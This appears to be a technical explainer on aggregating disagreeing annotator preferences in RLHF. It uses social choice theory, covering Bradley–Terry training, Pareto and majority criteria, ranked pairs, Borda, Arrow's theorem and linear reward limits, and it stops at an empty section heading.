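# Can Pareto, majority and margin criteria hold together when human feedback is aggregated for RLHF?

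## Background: how disagreeing judgments become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of an AI system's outputs to train it. Developers use it when people can recognize a good output but can't define one exactly. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a program learns from the comparisons to give any response a score called its reward, and further training pushes the system towards responses with high rewards.

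Annotators often disagree, and when they do, a single reward per response cannot match all their preferences. Three requirements for that reward seem reasonable. The Pareto criterion requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. The majority criterion requires the same when only a majority prefers it. Majority preferences can contradict one another, so the margin criterion requires that when one has to be overridden, it is the one with the narrowest majority. Whether one reward can meet all three requirements depends partly on which rankings the reward model can produce, and researchers disagree about which requirement should take priority when it cannot.

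### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they have the first model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts in the second step and 31,000 in the third. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF remains the main method where quality is a matter of preference.

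A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. Annotators sometimes rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

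To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry (BT) model, which dates from 1952 and which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on graded feedback, still describes as a popular choice. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

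Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Developers then choose the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the BT loss, summed over all comparisons of a preferred response y⁺ with a rejected response y⁻:

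loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response is far ahead and keeps growing as it falls behind.

In the last step, the developers maximize the average reward of the model's responses minus a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this step, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_ref. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each response y to a prompt x would be proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward. The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward affects these probabilities.

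### Why fitting one reward is a form of voting

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

When the choice is between blue and red alone, three people choose blue and two choose red. The BT loss is smallest where σ(r(blue) − r(red)) = 3/5, which puts blue ahead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Because the five people like different colours, this gap reflects how the group divided, rather than a statistical estimate from noisy readings of one underlying quality. With β = 0.1, the next step of training multiplies the odds of blue against red by about 58. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that optimization can magnify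 aggregation errors that look minor in the reward itself.

Green is a third option. Three of the five prefer blue to green, so fitting that pair alone also gives a difference of 0.41, which would make the rewards for red and green equal. But all five prefer red to green, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as red's reward rises further above green's. No three rewards fit all three pairs, so the fitted rewards have to be a compromise, and the choice of loss determines what kind.

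Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, deals with choosing a compromise among conflicting preferences. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, reward modelling involves preference aggregation as well as estimation. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that fitting by maximum likelihood suits people who are all estimating one truth. Where people differ in their values or priorities, they argue, it makes more sense to specify the properties an aggregation method should have and check whether the method has them.

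Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out the limits of the analogy with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, each annotator compares a few responses out of an unlimited number, and the reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen. Much of the theory nevertheless starts from complete rankings of a finite set. Ge and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that it only strengthens their negative results, because if a method violates a criterion even with complete rankings, sparse data can't be the cause.

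### The criteria

In the language of voting, a prompt with one response is a candidate and an annotator is a voter. (In some papers a written principle takes the annotator's place.) The profile is the collection of all voters' rankings of the same candidates. The pairwise support w(a over b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b, and the majority margin of a over b is w(a over b) − w(b over a). With no ties, it runs from just above 0 for the barest majority to 1 for a unanimous preference. The colour example has these:

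| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Blue, red | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Blue, green | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns rewards, which rank the candidates from highest to lowest. Five criteria for such rules matter here.

- Pareto optimality (PO), also called unanimity: if every voter prefers a to b, the reward of a is higher than that of b.
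- Pairwise majority consistency (PMC): if one available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. A ranking is available if the reward model can produce it.
- Condorcet consistency: the rule puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate, taken one at a time.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the voters place a candidate first, so does the rule. (Maura-Rivero and colleagues write "at least half", under which two candidates could qualify at once.)
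- Margin priority: the rule may reverse a majority preference only if no available ranking combines it with the respected preferences whose margins are at least as large.

In the colour example, if every ranking is available, the ranking blue, red, green meets all five criteria. It agrees with the majority on each pair, so it is the PMC ranking, and three of the five voters put blue first.

A PMC ranking may not exist. Suppose that Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This is a Condorcet cycle, and any ranking must overrule at least one of its majorities. The three margins here are equal, so margin priority does not determine which majority to overrule, but it does when the margins differ. Suppose that of twenty voters, fifteen prefer red to green,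 thirteen prefer green to blue, and eleven prefer blue to red. The margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so margin priority gives the ranking red, green, blue, which overrules the eleven voters who prefer blue to red.

Neither PMC nor PO implies the other. A PMC ranking always respects unanimity, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. But PMC places no requirement on a rule when no PMC ranking is available, so a rule can satisfy PMC and still violate PO. In the colour example, the ranking red, blue, green satisfies PO but overrules a majority.

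A candidate that more than half of the voters rank first is a Condorcet winner, since those voters are enough to win each of its pairwise comparisons. Condorcet consistency therefore implies majority consistency. The converse fails, because a Condorcet winner need not be ranked first by a majority. For example, if two of five voters rank red > green > blue, two rank blue > green > red, and the fifth ranks green first, then green is the Condorcet winner with only one first-place vote.

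Whenever a PMC ranking exists, the Condorcet winner is at the top of it. But Condorcet consistency is not strictly a weaker version of PMC, although *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) calls it one. The paper's own first lemma constructs a method that satisfies PO and PMC and can still fail Condorcet consistency. This is possible because a cycle among the other options can rule out a PMC ranking even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters put yellow first and rank the rest red-green-blue, green-blue-red and blue-red-green, while two others rank red-green-blue and blue-green-red and put yellow last. Yellow is the Condorcet winner because a majority puts it first, but the other three colours form a cycle, so there is no PMC ranking. No pair is unanimous either, so a rule could put yellow last without violating PO or PMC.

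### Three voting rules

Three classical voting rules come up repeatedly in work on RLHF. The Borda rule ranks candidates by the total number of times voters prefer them to another candidate. The Copeland rule ranks candidates by how many others they beat in pairwise majority votes. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking that orders the fewest pairs of candidates differently from the voters, totaled over all voters.

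In the colour example, Copeland gives blue two wins, red one and green none, so it returns the PMC ranking. Kemeny returns the same ranking because blue, red, green produces four disagreements with the voters and every other ranking produces more. The four arise because two voters disagree with ranking blue over red, and the same two disagree with ranking blue over green.

The Borda count gives red 7 points (five wins over green and two over blue), blue 6 (three over each of the others) and green 2 (both over blue). The resulting ranking is red, blue, green, although three of the five voters like blue best. This ranking satisfies PO, since red stays above green, but violates PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. BT training with an unrestricted reward ranks candidates as Borda does, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues count these violations as a defect of RLHF.

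Borda still has defenders, because it tends to favour a broadly acceptable candidate over one with a narrow majority behind it. In the example, nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that the rule also rewards blandness.

The rules also use different information from the profile. Copeland uses only the winner of each pairwise vote, so theorists call it a C1 rule. It would have given blue the same two wins if blue had beaten red by five votes to none. Borda and Kemeny both use the size of the majorities.

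### Four quantities called "margin"

Papers on reward learning use the word "margin" for at least four things, and a claim about one may not hold for another.

- The majority margin, defined above, describes how voters divide. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count heads and not shares, so their margin for blue over red is 1 where the table has 0.2.
- The reward gap is the difference between the rewards of two candidates. It is a property of the fitted model. Halpern and colleagues use "margin" for this in one part of their survey and for the majority margin in another.
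- A minimum gap is a number that the designer picks in advance. Nasipuri and colleagues require the reward of a to exceed that of b by at least η whenever they want a above b, and call η the margin.
- An annotator's stated strength of preference is a rating such as "significantly better" or "slightly better".

The fourth has already been used in the BT loss. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, the developers subtracted a term from the reward gap inside the loss, so that the preferred response needed a larger lead in reward when raters preferred it strongly. In the larger of two variants, the term was 3 for "significantly better" and fell to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". It improved the reward model on pairs that were easy to tell apart. Meta dropped the term for the next generation because the improvements diminished with more data, according to *The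 Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Margin priority depends only on the majority margin. Suppose the three voters who prefer blue to red barely care, while the two who prefer red care a great deal. The majority margin is still 0.2 for blue. It is debatable whether strength of feeling should count, but ordinary rankings don't record it.

### Rewards that cannot produce every ranking

So far, any ranking of the responses has been possible. That holds if developers can set each response's reward separately, as in a lookup table. But a real reward model has to score responses it hasn't seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text. Changing its parameters to raise one response's reward also changes the rewards of others.

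Theorists mostly study the simplest such model, the linear reward. Each candidate c has a fixed feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers, and its reward is the inner product of x_c with a parameter vector θ, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training can change θ but not the features. This corresponds to replacing a language model's last layer and training only the new one, with the model's internal representation of the text as the features. Developers often train the representation as well, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case.

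A ranking is feasible if some reward in the permitted class produces it without ties. Nasipuri and colleagues give the smallest example of how this limits the possible rankings. Three candidates have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. If θ is positive, the reward rises with the feature and the order is 2, 1, 0. If θ is negative, the order is 0, 1, 2. Only these two of the six rankings are feasible, and both put the middle candidate second.

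With d features, a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 candidates, provided that their feature vectors are not specially aligned. With more candidates, some rankings become impossible, and the share that remains feasible falls quickly. For example, ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings, but a linear reward with two features can produce at most 90 of them. For each of the 45 pairs of responses, the parameter vectors that give both responses the same reward form a line through the origin. These lines divide the plane of parameter vectors into at most 90 sectors, one for each feasible ranking.

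The criteria's requirements then depend on where the candidates lie. If green is at 0, red at 1 and blue at 2, the ranking blue, red, green is feasible, and PMC requires it. If red and blue swap positions, the only feasible rankings are red, blue, green and its reverse. No reward can then put blue first, whatever the majority prefers, so PMC no longer requires anything. PO still requires red above green, which leaves red, blue, green, the same ranking Borda gave.

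Ge and colleagues exclude profiles like this last one by assuming that every voter's own ranking is feasible. A candidate that a majority of voters rank first can then always come first in a feasible ranking, because those voters' own rankings put it there. However, the assumption does not ensure that the PMC ranking is feasible, and a linear reward fitted with the BT loss can still reverse a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues do not make this assumption, arguing that nobody can test it without asking each voter for a complete ranking.

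## What can hold together when every ranking is available

If developers can set each response's reward separately, every ranking is feasible, and PO, PMC and margin priority can all hold at once, because the ranked pairs voting rule satisfies all three. Training with the BT loss satisfies PO if annotators compare every pair equally often, but it can overrule a majority even when no cycle forces it to.

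### Ranked pairs

The economist Nicolaus Tideman published the rule in 1987. It has four steps.

1. For each pair of candidates, find which one the majority prefers, and by what margin.
2. Sort these majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and accept each preference, unless it would close a cycle with preferences already accepted. In that case, reject it.
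4. Rank the candidates in the order that the accepted preferences give.

If no pair is tied and a tie-break chosen in advance orders equal margins, the last step always gives one complete ranking, because the accepted preferences contain no cycle and settle every pair. If the procedure rejected "a over b", a chain of accepted preferences already led from b down to a, so b ranks above a.

The proofs that this ranking meets the criteria are short.

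- Margin priority: suppose the ranking reverses a majority preference for a over b. The procedure rejected that preference because a chain of accepted ones already led from b to a. Those came earlier in the list, so their margins are at least as large. Every ranking that respects them puts b above a, so no ranking can combine them with a over b.
- PO: unanimous preferences have a margin of 1, so they head the list. They cannot form a cycle, because each voter's own ranking contains all of them. The procedure therefore accepts them all.
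- PMC: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the majority preferences contain no cycle. The procedure accepts them all and returns that ranking.
- Condorcet consistency: let c be the Condorcet winner. The procedure could reject c over x only if a chain of accepted preferences led from x to c. The last link of that chain would be a majority preference for some candidate over c, and there is none. So c comes first.

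When all the margins differ, ranked pairs is also the only rule that satisfies margin priority. Margin priority requires a rule to respect each preference in the list that fits with the larger ones already respected, and no ranking that respects those could include a preference that does not fit. For a linear reward, ranked pairs must be modified to also check that some parameter vector can produce the accepted preferences.

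### Four rules on one cycle

Suppose that of 100 voters, 25 rank A > B > C, 35 rank B > C > A, 20 rank C > A > B and 20 rank A > C > B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the three majorities consist of different people and together form a Condorcet cycle.

| Rule | Scores | Result | Effect on the majorities |
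|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | One win each | Three-way tie | Reverses none, but leaves all three undecided |
| Borda | A 110, B 95, C 95 | A first, B and C tied | Reverses C over A, leaves B over C undecided |
| Kemeny | 130 disagreements for A, B, C; 140 for the next best, C, A, B | A, B, C | Reverses C over A |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts A over B and B over C, rejects C over A | A, B, C | Reverses C over A |

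Copeland is a C1 rule, so it cannot separate the candidates. Borda adds up the sizes of the wins, and B and C tie because B beats C by 20 votes but gets 20 fewer votes than C does against A (35 rather than 55).

With three candidates and distinct margins, Kemeny and ranked pairs always agree, but with four they can differ. In another vote, the margins are 11 votes for A over B, 9 for A over C, 7 for D over A, 5 for B over D, 3 for C over D and 1 for B over C. Ranked pairs accepts the first three preferences, so it must reject B over D and C over D, and it returns D, A, B, C. Kemeny returns A, B, C, D, which reverses only D over A, a margin of 7, whereas the ranked pairs result reverses margins of 5 and 3, a total of 8. Kemeny violates margin priority here because D over A is compatible with both of the larger preferences.

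In *p-orderings*, Aazami and Bray (2025) connect Kemeny and ranked pairs through a single family of methods. Each method scores a ranking by raising the margin of every majority it overrules to a power p and adding the results, then chooses the ranking with the smallest total. With p = 1 this is Kemeny. With p = 2, the totals in the four-candidate example are 49 for Kemeny's ranking and 34 for the ranked pairs ranking, so Kemeny's is no longer chosen. They prove that when the margins are distinct and none is zero, every large enough p gives the ranked pairs ranking. Kemeny therefore lets several small majorities outweigh a larger one, which ranked pairs never does. As p approaches zero, the method just counts the majorities a ranking overrules.

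Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs all satisfy PO, PMC and Condorcet consistency, so these criteria don't determine which rule is better. Copeland, for example, satisfies PO because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every candidate that b beats, so a has more wins.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A common reading of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is that no rule can respect both unanimity and majorities. Ranked pairs is a counterexample, so the theorem must say something else. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, it concerns at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, at least two. No rule then meets all of these conditions:

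- Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every profile of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the rule satisfies PO.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the order of a and b in the result depends only on how each voter orders a and b.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.

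The list does not include a majority criterion. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs meet every condition on it except IIA. In the 100-voter example, ranked pairs puts A above C. If every voter moves B to the bottom and changes nothing else, the cycle disappears and ranked pairs puts C above A, even though no voter's preference between A and C has changed.

Any rule that satisfies PMC must break IIA in this way. With B at the bottom of every ballot, the majority ranking is C, A, B, so PMC requires C above A. IIA then requires C above A in the original profile too. By the same reasoning, moving A to the bottom shows that B must be above C, and moving C to the bottom shows that A must be above B. No ranking can meet all three requirements. This argument does not rely on unanimity, so dropping PO would not resolve the conflict between the majority criterion and IIA.

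Giving up IIA is a drawback in RLHF because the candidates are whatever responses the developers happened to sample. In the colour example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Borda ranks blue above red when those are the only options, but red above blue once green is added, even though no one ranks green first. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Beyond Arrow* when they ranked language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. In 44 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of two others.

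Under ranked pairs, removing the last-placed candidate leaves the order of the rest unchanged, as Aazami and Bray note. The rule also resists clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding a clone cannot take the win away from an unrelated candidate or from the clone's own group. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), Tideman's original definition did not quite achieve this, and he and Thomas Zavist repaired it in 1989. The property is useful for language models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, sampled responses often include many paraphrases of one answer, and the BT loss is sensitive to how many there are. But *Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes a rival rule, shows that under ranked pairs, adding a candidate can still make the original winner lose, even if a majority prefers that winner to the newcomer and the newcomer also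 loses.

The economist Eric Maskin thinks IIA is too strong. In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), he replaces it with a weaker condition, adds standard conditions for majority rule between two options, and finds that the impossibility disappears. But his argument is part of a defence of Borda, which violates PMC. Rejecting IIA allows majority rule among three or more candidates but does not by itself favour it.

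Dropping unrestricted domain also avoids Arrow's impossibility result. Suppose the candidates can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, pairwise majorities then never cycle, and following them satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Developers can't assume that annotators' preferences have this structure, and how often cycles occur is an empirical question.

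### Mishra's application of Arrow and Sen to RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating all annotators alike. In his example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1 > 2 > 3, 45% rank them 2 > 3 > 1, and 25% rank them 3 > 1 > 2. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle because 75% prefer 2 to 3, 70% prefer 3 to 1, and 55% prefer 1 to 2.

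A voting rule can treat annotators equally. Ranked pairs gives every annotator the same weight, and here it returns 2, 3, 1. But the theorem shows that any developer who wants such a rule must give up one of Arrow's other conditions. Developers can do this in different ways, with different results. From the five rankings in the colour example, Borda would favour red and ranked pairs would favour blue. Mishra's recommendation that developers publish their voting rule is sound, because two companies with identical feedback could otherwise train different models without anyone knowing why.

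Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights, which covers rules that choose one or more acceptable options from any profile. No such rule can both exclude every option that all voters rank below some other option and give at least two people the right to decide one pair each. In Mishra's example, two annotators judge three statements: that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is too complicated to say (3). The first annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the right to decide between 1 and 3. The second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the right to decide between 2 and 3.

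The example as written contains no conflict. The ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the only unanimous preference, which is for 3 over 1. A conflict appears if the second annotator instead ranks them 1, 2, 3. The first annotator's right then rules out 1 in favour of 3, and the second's rules out 3 in favour of 2. Both annotators prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out 2, and no option is left.

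Mishra infers that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem supports a weaker claim, since it guarantees a conflict for some profiles and many profiles have none. The theorem also has no bearing on whether PO and majority rule are compatible, because a majority criterion gives no individual the right to decide a pair alone. It matters to developers who want to promise users such rights while using a single model for everyone.

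### BT training ranks candidates by Borda score

Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward is unrestricted. Averaged over the comparisons of each pair, the BT loss is

L(r) = −Σ w(a over b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates, and w is the pairwise support. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For candidate a, this gives

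Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ w(a over b),

with both sums over all b other than a. The right-hand side is a's Borda score, expressed in shares of voters. To compare candidates, define f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), now summing over all candidates including a itself. The extra term is σ(0) = 1/2, so

f(r(a)) = Borda(a) + 1/2.

The function f is the same for every candidate and always rises with t, so one candidate has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

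For the five voters in the colour example, solving these equations gives rewards of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Red is now ahead of blue by 0.31, whereas blue was ahead by 0.41 when only blue and red were fitted. With β = 0.1, the next step of training multiplies the odds of red against blue by about 21.

PO follows from the equivalence, because a voter who prefers a to b gives a at least one more Borda point than b. If all of them do, a's total is higher. PMC fails, as the colour example shows, and for three candidates there is an exact condition. If the majority ranking is a, b, c, BT training puts b above a when

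margin(b over c) > 2 · margin(a over b) + margin(a over c).

In the colour example, 1.0 is greater than 0.4 + 0.2, so a large majority on one pair can reverse a smaller majority on another, even though a ranking exists that respects both.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation at the minimum to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on rating tournament players. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that the preference probabilities came from a BT model. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in roughly its current form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

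Siththaranjan and colleagues cover a case the derivation above leaves out. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows, so no finite reward minimizes it. They add a small penalty on the squared rewards, which guarantees a minimum and leaves the Borda ranking intact. They also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three voters who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, the Borda scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and BT training would put blue first.

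### When some pairs get more comparisons than others

Real datasets rarely cover all pairs evenly. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied pooling comparisons from many people and fitting one set of rewards to them by maximum likelihood. An earlier project had used this method on online workers' judgments about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The paper's results cover the BT model and a large family of similar models.

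They proved that the method is monotonic, meaning that an extra win for a over b never lowers a or raises b relative to any other candidate. They also proved that it violates PMC. In their example, a beats b by 3 comparisons to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the BT rewards are 0.32 for b, 0 for a and −1.26 for c. The same percentages with equal numbers of comparisons give the same order, so the uneven numbers don't cause the violation. When the researchers sampled three-candidate datasets uniformly from those with a majority ranking, BT training violated PMC in 16.6% of them. The margin condition above and its counterpart for b and c give a rate of exactly one sixth.

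Noothigattu and colleagues do not regard this as pathological, because the model preserves a strong preference, even at the expense of a majority on another pair. That defence would be convincing if the two preferences conflicted, but the ranking a, b, c also agrees with the 10-to-1 preference. Reversing a and b only lets the rewards match the size of that preference more closely.

When some pairs have more comparisons than others, merging datasets can reverse a ranking that each dataset supports. Suppose that in one dataset a beats c by 6 to 4 and c beats b by 100 to 1. In another, a again beats c by 6 to 4, and b beats a by 100 to 1. BT training ranks a above c on each dataset separately, but on the merged data it ranks c first, b second and a third. This could not happen if every pair had the same number of comparisons, because merging would then only average the Borda scores.

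Even PO depends on how often each pair is compared. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a version of it that applies only if a beats b directly and, against every other candidate, wins more comparisons and loses fewer than b does. A unanimous preference may not meet that condition when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose that five of ten voters rank c > a > b > d, four rank a > b > d > c, and one ranks a > d > b > c. All ten prefer a to b. But if annotators only compare a with c, c with d, and b with d, the first two pairs tie and b beats d by nine to one, so the BT loss gives a, c and d the same reward and puts b 2.2 higher. Even if annotators compare each of those pairs 100 times and also compare a with b 10 times, and a wins all 10, b still finishes 0.98 ahead of a. An unrestricted reward can therefore reverse a unanimous preference if annotators rarely compare the two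 candidates directly.

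## Why a limited reward model breaks unanimity and majority rule

When the reward is unrestricted and annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality. With a linear reward, training can reverse a unanimous preference, even if every annotator ranks every response and each annotator's ranking matches some linear reward exactly. Some natural fixes also fall short, including training on the majority's verdict for each pair, counting disagreements instead of minimizing a smooth loss, and making the reward model more expressive. All sides accept these results but disagree about how to respond.

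### Fitting a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues study every rule that fits a linear reward by minimizing a total loss. For each voter and each pair, the rule takes the reward of the candidate that the voter likes less, subtracts the reward of the one that the voter likes more, and applies a function ℓ to the difference. The BT loss is the case ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x). They prove that any such rule violates both PO and PMC on some profile if ℓ meets two conditions:

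- Somewhere, ℓ takes a value below ℓ(0). Otherwise, setting every parameter to zero would minimize the loss, and the rule would have no basis for choosing one ranking over another.
- ℓ is strictly convex, or it is convex and never decreases. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points.)

Almost every loss function that developers would consider using meets these conditions, including the BT loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred candidate leads by a set amount. Convex losses are popular because they are practical to minimize.

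The proof needs only two features and six candidates. Three of the candidates, a, b and c, lie at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The other three, a′, b′ and c′, are near copies of these. For a small ε > 0, a′ and b′ lie ε to the left of a and b, and c′ lies at (−ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1. A majority of voters rank a > a′ > b > b′ > c′ > c. The rest rank c′ > c > b′ > b > a′ > a. The two groups agree only that c′ is better than c.

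In this example, two of the three voters are in the larger group, ε = 0.1, and δ = 0.5. For each group, the table gives a parameter vector that produces that group's ranking. It also gives the vector that minimizes the BT loss.

| Candidate | Features | Reward under (1, 4), two voters | Reward under (−1, 0), one voter | Fitted reward, θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
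| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The fitted reward matches the majority on fourteen of the fifteen pairs, and the exception is the only pair on which all voters agree. This also violates PMC, because the two voters' ranking is the majority ranking and a linear reward can produce it.

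The reward of c′ is −0.1·θ₁ + 0.05·θ₂, so putting c′ above c would require θ₂ to be more than twice θ₁. The lead of b over c is θ₁ + θ₂ and the lead of a over b is θ₁, so the first lead would have to be more than three times the second. But the voters split two to one on both of those pairs, and on a against c too. Fitting a, b and c alone gives two equal leads of 0.47, with θ₂ = 0. Moving far from that fit raises the loss a lot, because each of these three comparisons appears four times, once for every combination of originals and copies. Putting c′ and c in the right order lowers the loss very little by comparison. Their features are so similar that their rewards stay close together, and the loss on that pair stays near ln 2 whichever of them is ahead.

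The general proof follows the same steps. If ε is zero, each copy coincides with its original, and the total loss is a constant plus four times the loss for a, b and c, so the optimal parameters are the same as for a, b and c alone. Ge and colleagues show that for any loss of the usual kind, some split of the voters makes θ₁ exceed a positive bound at every optimum while θ₂ stays below another bound. If δ is small enough, c then beats c′. A slight increase in ε moves the optimum only slightly, so c still beats c′.

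The published proof mistakenly gives (1, 1) as the parameter vector for the larger group, but that vector ranks c above c′. The vector (1, 2/δ), which is (1, 4) in the table, produces the intended ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues noticed the error and say the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

The reversal is small in the training data but can be large elsewhere. The fitted reward puts c only 0.04 above c′, so with β = 0.1, the next step of training would multiply the odds of c against c′ by about 1.5. But a linear reward orders two responses by the direction of the difference between their features, and the gap in reward grows with the length of that difference. If an unseen response's features differed from another's by (−10, 5), all three voters would prefer it, but the fitted reward would put it 3.8 lower.

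### How disagreement limits the parameters

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the parameter vector. No such limit exists if all voters submit the same feasible ranking. Multiplying any vector that produces this ranking by ever larger numbers increases every preferred candidate's lead and brings every term of the BT loss closer to zero, so training produces the right order on every pair.

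Disagreement about pairs of candidates can limit the length of the parameter vector θ. If g is the reward gap between two candidates, the loss contains ln(1 + e^(−g)) from the voters who prefer one and ln(1 + e^g) from the voters who prefer the other. Whatever the weights on these terms, their sum grows without bound as g becomes large in either direction. If the disputed pairs differ in enough directions to span the feature space, any very long θ produces a large gap on at least one of them, and so a large loss. Within this limit, training favors the directions that reduce the loss most, which are those that many comparisons share or those that separate candidates whose features lie far apart.

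They isolate the effect in an example with one voter, so there is no disagreement, and impose the limit directly by requiring θ to have length 1. The three candidates are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−δ, δ). The voter's own parameter vector is (ε, 1). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the voter's rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.05 for c and 0 for b, so the voter ranks a > c > b.

The voter's own vector, shrunk to length 1, is about (0.45, 0.89). It ranks all three candidates correctly and has a total BT loss of 1.68. The best vector of length 1 is about (1.00, 0.06), with a loss of 1.34, but it wrongly ranks b above c. This happens because a lies far from the other two candidates, and almost all of a's lead depends on θ₁. Compared with the voter's vector, the best vector reduces the loss on the two pairs that include a by 0.40 in total and adds only 0.07 on the pair b and c. Any vector of length 1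 that ranks c above b has a loss of at least 1.49. Without the length limit, this error disappears, because scaling up (0.5, 1) drives the total loss toward zero.

Halpern and colleagues give a similar explanation. The loss for each comparison depends on which response has the higher reward and by how much, and a linear reward model computes all these gaps from the same few parameters.

The number of candidates matters for the same reason. With two features and three candidates that do not lie on one line, a linear reward can produce any combination of reward gaps between them, so BT training behaves as it would with an unrestricted reward and satisfies PO. Hollender and Kraiczy show that adding a fourth candidate can make BT training violate PO. Copying only c would be enough, without the copies of a and b.

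### Majority verdicts restore PMC but not PO

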